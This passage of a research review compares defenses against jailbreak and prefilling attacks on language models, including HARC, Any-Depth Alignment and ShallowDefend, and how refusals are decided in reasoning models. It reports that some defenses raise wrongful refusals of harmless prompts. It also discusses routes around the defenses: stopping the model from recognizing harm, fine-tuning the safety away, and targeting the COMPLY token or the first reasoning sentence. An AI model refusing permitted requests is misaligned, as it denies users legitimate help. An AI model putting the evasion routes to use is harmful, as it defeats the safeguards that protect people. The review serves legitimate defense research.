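Bach and colleagues turned their decoding experiment, which had lowered the scores of tokens that the base model still favored, into a training method. The trained model imitates a "teacher" whose raw token scores are

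$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\, \mathbf{z}_{\text{chat}} - 0.2\, \mathbf{z}_{\text{base}}$$

This exaggerates whatever difference safety training made. On harmful answers, the researchers add a penalty on the 100 tokens that the base model favors most over the chat model. The penalty is proportional to the sum of those tokens' squared scores in the model being trained.

Most of these tokens are line breaks, punctuation and common words, not harmful content. Because the penalty squares each score, it pushes all scores toward zero. This lowers the probability of tokens with positive scores but, contrary to the penalty's description, can raise the probability of tokens with negative scores. The results may therefore come more from the teacher than from the penalty.

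| Model | Prefilling success before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1 | 16.4 |

Llama-2 had the least to gain, and recovery examples did about as well on it (0.8%). On Qwen-2.5, nearly half of the attacks still worked. Scores on five general tests changed by at most 1.2 points, but the researchers did not measure wrongful refusals, and a model could resist prefilling by refusing too much. They ran the suffix attack only on Llama-2, where success fell from 51.0% to 0.4%. This is no better than the 1.6% for recovery examples, because results vary between searches by more than that difference.

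### Training harm recognition and refusal together

The training method of Chua and colleagues, HARC, starts from their finding that a model can register harm without refusing. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines between the residual stream and the harmfulness and refusal directions. For a margin $m$, the losses on harmful and harmless prompts are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

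The researchers apply the same losses to the average vector over the first 32 answer tokens. They describe this as coupling the two directions, so that activity along either one leads to refusal. But each loss is a sum of two terms, each of which depends on only one direction. The training pushes the model to produce both signals on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones, without directly teaching it to refuse because it has recognized harm.

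HARC cut average success over four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B, with almost no change in general ability. Unlike most defenses, it also lowered wrongful refusals on XSTest, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced attack success on Llama to 15.7% but raised wrongful refusals to 23.9%. HARC's main advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is therefore far fewer wrongful refusals. This advantage may not come from the coupling losses, because HARC also includes a term, absent from the ordinary fine-tuning, that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

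CodeAttack was again the exception, falling only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. The researchers explain that its prompts produce hardly any harm signal for the training to strengthen. An attack can get around this defense without targeting refusal if it keeps the model from recognizing the request as harmful.

HARC is also easy to undo for anyone who can train the model, since about 160 harmful examples were enough. Chua and colleagues suggest that the small, targeted change that preserves the model's abilities is easier to reverse.

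### Inserting the start of a turn into the answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* turns its insertion of template tokens into a defense that doesn't change the model's weights. While the model writes, the defense inserts the tokens at regular intervals into a copy of the conversation. One version lets the model write up to 20 more tokens and ends the answer if they contain a refusal. The other ends the answer if the linear classifier detects harm at the inserted tokens.

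On Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens prefilled, the version that waits for a refusal stopped 79–94% of answers, and the classifier stopped at least 99.7%. The classifier also cut the average success rate of four prompt attacks, including GCG, from more than 50% to 2% when it checked every 25 tokens. It wrongly stopped 0.4% of answers to XSTest's harmless prompts and at most 1.8% on seven general tests. The check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length.

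After 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training, the classifier still stopped over 99% of answers with 100 harmful tokens prefilled, while recovery training had become less effective. The model's signal of harm therefore lasts longer than its tendency to act on that signal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety depends only on the first words of an answer.

This kind of defense works only where the developer runs the model, because anyone who has the weights can switch off the check. Some harmful text may also reach the user before the next check.

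### The targets behind the numbers

The table lists the attacks in each method's main tests and whether any of them adapted to the defense.

| Method | Attacks in the main tests | Adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples (Qi and colleagues) | prefilling, GCG, repeated sampling | no |
| Penalties (Bach and colleagues) | prefilling, GCG on Llama-2 only | no |
| DeepRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | prefilling, GCG, CodeAttack, handwritten prompts, removal of the direction | only the recomputed direction |
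| HARC (Chua and colleagues) | PAIR, persuasion, nested fiction, CodeAttack | no |
| Inserted template tokens (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | prefilling, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP | no |

A suffix search partly adapts to a defended model because it uses that model's own probabilities, but its target stays the same. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the search still rewarded only an agreeing opening. Recovery training teaches the model to refuse even after such an opening, so the search can reach its target and still get a refusal. Searching for the old target still produced a harmful answer 19% of the time. A search that scored the whole answer would also reward prompts that prevent the later refusal, and it would probably succeed more often. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to their method may work.

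The main reason to expect this is that circuit breaking, which also trains a model to break off after a harmful start, held up much worse against attacks using the judge-score target than against those using the usual one. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the five methods in the table.

HARC's main tests include neither prefilling nor a search for an affirmative prefix, so it is unclear how the method compares with recovery examples, even on the attacks that prompted the discussion of shallow training. Chua and colleagues say tests with adapted attacks are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment.

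An optimization target adapted to the inserted template tokens would have to favor both a harmful answer and a low classifier score. This may be difficult because the harmful text comes before the inserted tokens. But the suffix does too, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes act mainly by changing the information the template tokens carry. The suffixes in the main tests were not optimized to affect tokens inserted later, so their failure is little evidence of how well suffixes optimized to do so would work.

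Nearly all of these results come from open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, although Chua and colleagues also trained two models of about 70 billion. Only one of the five papers, *Any-Depth Alignment*, tests a leading company's closed model, Claude Sonnet 4. That model dates from May 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

In a chat model that answers immediately, the choice between refusing and complying has to occur at the last template token. A reasoning model first generates reasoning about the request, and the choice can occur anywhere in it.

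Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point where the outcome is settled. They chose requests where different reasoning texts led to very different answers, but the same reasoning nearly always led to the same answer. For 32 such requests per model, they cut the reasoning after the first sentence, the second, and so on, and had the model finish ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it emerged gradually over the whole reasoning text.

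The first sentence could matter even when the alternatives meant nearly the same thing. For a request about identity theft, one opening presented the crime as a problem the model was trying to work out, and the answers averaged 0.98 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Another described it as a question from someone else, and the average was 0.00. The same two openings had similar effects on a second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs (1.00 and 0.13). No simple rule explained this, since a third opening that also presented the crime as a problem to work out averaged only 0.18.

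The distilled model also seems to have a shallow refusal, at the start of its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate another model's reasoning may learn the form of that reasoning without its function. But OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules and rewarded it for the result. The two models also differ in size and design, so the training method may not explain why they behave differently. The researchers chose requests for which the reasoning made the most difference, and GPT-OSS-20B refuses many others regardless of what it writes first.

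A model can also reason about safety and still fail to refuse. When Bach and colleagues prefilled the answers of the original Qwen-3-8B, it discussed safety in 145 of 384 responses, and 136 of those were harmful. After their training, it discussed safety in 231 responses, and 35 of those were harmful. The training appears to have changed how the model acts on its safety reasoning more than how often it reasons about safety.

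### Making the decision explicit

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, leaves in place the control that a few early tokens have over the rest of the output and uses it for defense. The model first assesses what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm. It then writes COMPLY or REFUSE before writing the reply.

The training conversations come from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can grade the decision. If $\ell$ is the model's decision in the last turn and $g$ the correct one, the reward is

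$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell = g \text{ and the reply is not empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second condition prevents the model from earning the reward by writing REFUSE and stopping there. The rule does not check the reply's content. It relies on the reply following from the decision, and in the paper's tests, forcing the decision REFUSE produced a safe reply every time, even before training. Qi and colleagues had similarly found that base models rarely gave harmful answers when forced to open with a refusal.

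The paper tested the method on attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. Most of the gain on Llama came from the training, since the new format alone raised the share only to 66.3%. On Qwen, the format alone raised it to 71.8%, slightly more than half of the gain. Attacks written by people remained the hardest to resist, with 58.5% safe replies on Llama and 75.2% on Qwen.

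The paper seems to understate the loss of helpfulness, which it describes as modest. In its own results, wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen. Both trained models also refused more than half of XSB, another set of harmless prompts. Some of the extra safety therefore probably comes from refusing more of everything that looks suspicious.

### What counts as an opening

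In an ordinary chat model, an affirmative prefix comes straight after the prompt. In a reasoning model, the visible answer comes after a reasoning text $z$, and the probability that it opens with the prefix $s$ is

$$P(s \mid a) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid a)\, P(s \mid a, z)$$

An attack can't sum over every possible reasoning text. It could hold one text fixed and compute only the second factor, but the model may almost never write that text in response to the prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, StrongREJECT scores had an average standard deviation of only 0.003 once the reasoning was fixed, partly because the model refuses so often. Once the reasoning is written, an agreeing opening in the visible answer can usually change little.

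The equivalent of "Sure, here is" therefore depends on the model. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it is probably the first sentence of the reasoning, at least for requests that the model sometimes answers. In a model trained with *ShallowDefend*, it is the word COMPLY, so the probability of that word is the obvious target for testing the defense. GPT-OSS-20B doesn't seem to have a short passage that decides the outcome, so a meaningful target would have to score complete responses, including the effect of the reasoning. The 4.0% success rate that Tan and colleagues measured on this model with the usual prefix may be due as much to targeting the wrong part of the text as to strong safety training.
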